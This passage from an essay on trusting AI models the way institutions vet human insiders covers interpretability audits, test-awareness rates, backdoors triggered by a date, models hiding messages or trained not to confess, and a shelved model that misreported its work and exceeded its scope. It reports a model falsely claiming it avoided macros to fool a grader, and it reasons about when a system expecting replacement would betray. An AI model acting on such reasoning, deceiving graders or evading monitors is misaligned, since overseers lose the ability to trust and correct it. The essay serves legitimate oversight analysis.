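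Searching the training data worked better. The target had learned about the biases from invented papers that described a fictional Oxford study. When the auditor could search the part of the data that contained these papers, it often found them almost at once, and the translations added nothing. Ames's bank records had been more useful than his polygraph charts for much the same reason. But an agency that buys a model from a company may never see the model's training data.

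Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translations of a model's internal activity often contain false details, such as quotations from a text that never included them. They therefore put more trust in recurring themes and look for confirmation from other methods. The process is also too expensive to use for monitoring a model all the time. A commentary, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, warns that if developers reward models for internal activity that looks harmless in translation, the models may learn to produce activity that translates as harmless whether or not it is.

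### When a model recognises the test

An employee who knows about an inspection in advance can prepare for it, as the guards at Y-12 did. A model may be able to tell from the wording of a task that it is a test. Anthropic used its translations to look for signs of this and found them in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions during programming, although the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. It also found them on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, but in less than 1 per cent of conversations with ordinary users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

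These percentages are approximate. The researchers translated the activity at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any of the translations referred to a test. A different rule would have given different percentages. In the blackmail test, the method found fewer signs of suspicion than the model had expressed openly. But the signs generally became rarer when the researchers rewrote tests to resemble real requests, so the method probably does detect some suspicion.

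A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, just as a candidate who knows she is sitting an exam may still answer honestly. In at least one case, however, Anthropic's researchers saw signs of concealment. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line claiming that it had not. The translations suggested that the line, like Crundwell's false invoices, was meant to deceive, in this case whoever graded the work. The model did not state this purpose in its written output.

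Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives supervisors another source of evidence, but that source may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to stay within its authorised scope. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had also become harder to monitor through its written reasoning. If so, its good results deserve a little less confidence than the same results from a model whose reasoning was easier to follow.

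Martin and Mercer note that a model's training data may have included every known insider case. Hanssen had to learn the FBI's methods on the job, but a model might have learned about them from the inquiry into his case.

On balance, inspection still makes AI easier to trust than a person. Ames could learn from his first polygraph test before he took the second, but an auditor who fails with one copy of a model can try a better method on another copy that has no memory of the first attempt.

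### A thousand copies of one clerk

Suppose an office can either employ 1,000 clerks or run 1,000 copies of one model. Each clerk has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The model has a 1 per cent chance of having a hidden fault, which every copy would share. Each disloyal clerk or faulty copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being detected each month.

| | 1,000 clerks | 1,000 copies |
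|---|---|---|
| Average number that are bad | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is bad | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all are bad | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that two who check each other are both bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Monthly chance of a discovery, if ten clerks or all the copies are bad | About 1% | About 63% |
| What one discovery exposes | One clerk | Every copy |

An office of human clerks will almost certainly have some disloyal ones, but never hundreds. If copies of one AI model do the work instead, probably none will be faulty, but if one is, they all will be, which a bank would find harder to survive than a few thieves.

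Separation of duties also loses much of its value when two copies of the same model check each other. Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different companies for such checks, but this helps only as far as the models have different faults. If the first model is faulty once in 100 times, and the second is faulty in one-fifth of those cases, both will be faulty about once in 500 times. That is better than the one in 100 for two copies of the same model, but much worse than the clerks' one in 10,000.

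Faulty copies are easier to discover than a disloyal clerk. In this example, a given disloyal clerk would go undetected for 83 years on average, while the first faulty copy would probably be discovered within a month or so. But this assumes that copies slip at random. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to change their behaviour on a certain date. A thousand copies of such a model would all go wrong on the same day, so they would provide no more warning than one.

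Somebody also has to realise that the fault is shared. A thousand customers could each see one odd result and dismiss it as a local accident, just as the CIA explained its lost sources one by one. A developer is better placed to see the pattern. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared five of these conversations and suspected a common cause. They then found faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. The fault was harmless, but the case shows how one discovery can explain strange behaviour in many places.

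### What long service means for a model

Crundwell had worked for Dixon for two decades before she opened her secret account, and everyone at City Hall was judging the same person throughout. AI models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in between (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, 2026). An office that had used "Astra" since September could have worked with two different systems under nearly the same name.

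It might make more sense to measure a model's service in tasks. A widely used model can do more work in ten weeks than a clerk does in a career, so evidence of its competence builds up quickly, but evidence of how it handles rare events does not. If an office changes its director every five years, ten weeks of work will probably provide no evidence of how the model behaves during such a change, no matter how many invoices it has processed.

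Even an unchanged model may not behave consistently. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers gradually alter a system's standing instructions. They also warn of added risk when an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original model did. Graves recommends rechecking a model when its training changes or when developers discover new ways models can fail. The FBI waited 20 years to reinvestigate Hanssen, but if an agency waited even one year to recheck a model, it might have stopped using the model by then.

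Rapid replacement should make a long-term plot harder, and so should a lack of memory. Many systems keep nothing from one task to the next, so they could not decide in March to steal in September and then remember the decision. But a fixed disposition can produce the same behavior without memory. A model inclined to misbehave only when it could make payments would behave well on every task before then, even if it remembered none of them. The model that praised only Anthropic's researchers did not need to remember past conversations to do so.

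Other systems keep notes between tasks, and a plan could survive in them. But investigators could read the notes, so keeping a plan there would be risky unless the wording disguised it.

A plan would be less likely to survive the replacement of the model. The new version might still share the old one's fault if the developer trained both on the same data, or trained the new one on text written by the old one. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately did something like the second. They had a version of Claude act out each behaviour in sample conversations, then passed the behaviour to Llama by training it on those conversations. They also trained some models to hide messages about AI welfare in their output, but only when a model judged that it was writing training data. Because researchers arranged all of this, it is evidence that dispositions can pass between models, not that any model has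 tried to pass one on.

Without such a route, an insider that expects to be replaced has little reason to wait. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced in the next three months, runs no other risk and does not mind delay. Under the earlier rule for a single betrayal, waiting is worthwhile only if its access will more than double in that time. It should therefore act early, while it can still do relatively little harm. If its successor would pursue the same goal, though, it would lose nothing by being replaced, and waiting could still be worthwhile.

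A model's short service gives less reason for trust than a person's long service, but it may also give the model less opportunity for the patient betrayal that makes long service misleading.

### Withdrawing a model

Institutions can act on much weaker evidence against a model than would be fair against a person. Ames and Montes kept their access while the FBI built its cases against them, but an agency that suspects a model can save a copy as evidence and shut down all the others the same day. A false alarm also does less harm. Peter Karlow lost his career because his original name fitted a clue, whereas a wrongly suspected model can be back in use the following week.

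An institution may still hesitate to withdraw a model it has come to depend on. Suppose a benefits office receives 4,000 claims a day and has cut its staff from 200 to ten because a model now processes them all. If each person can process 20 claims a day, withdrawing the model would make the backlog grow by 3,800 a day. The office's managers would have a strong reason to accept an innocent explanation for anything odd the model did. If the Financial Times is right, the National Security Agency went on using Anthropic's Mythos while its own department officially treated the company as a supply chain risk.

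A second supplier would reduce this pressure if the office had already tested that supplier's model on its own claims. Keeping one would cost money every year and seem wasteful until the office needed it.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Refusing a model is easiest before anybody depends on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and how it reported its work to users.

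The Defense Intelligence Agency kept Montes on after its background check raised doubts about her honesty. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved a model for faults like those the agency overlooked, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. Its rival Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

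OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI's agents had also caused several security incidents that year, although Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the most recent one. The decision shows that tests can lead a developer to reject a model, but a company under less scrutiny might have applied a lower standard.

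Tests are also good at finding faults like these. A model that openly exceeds its instructions during testing is more like the spies who failed at their first attempt than like Montes. A model that behaved well until after its release would have passed the tests.

Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI planned to keep the system underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further for later GPT-6 models, so GPT-6.2 Astra may derive from the version OpenAI refused to release. Bloomberg reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. InfoCity's Russian-language report, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), adds that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, the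 first of its public models to receive that rating. Neither report gives GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the tests of scope and honesty that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

Those results would be worth having, but a model that passes after retraining might have lost the fault or might have learned to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately produced the second outcome by training their models not to confess. Afterwards, the models confessed far less often but still had the same behaviours.
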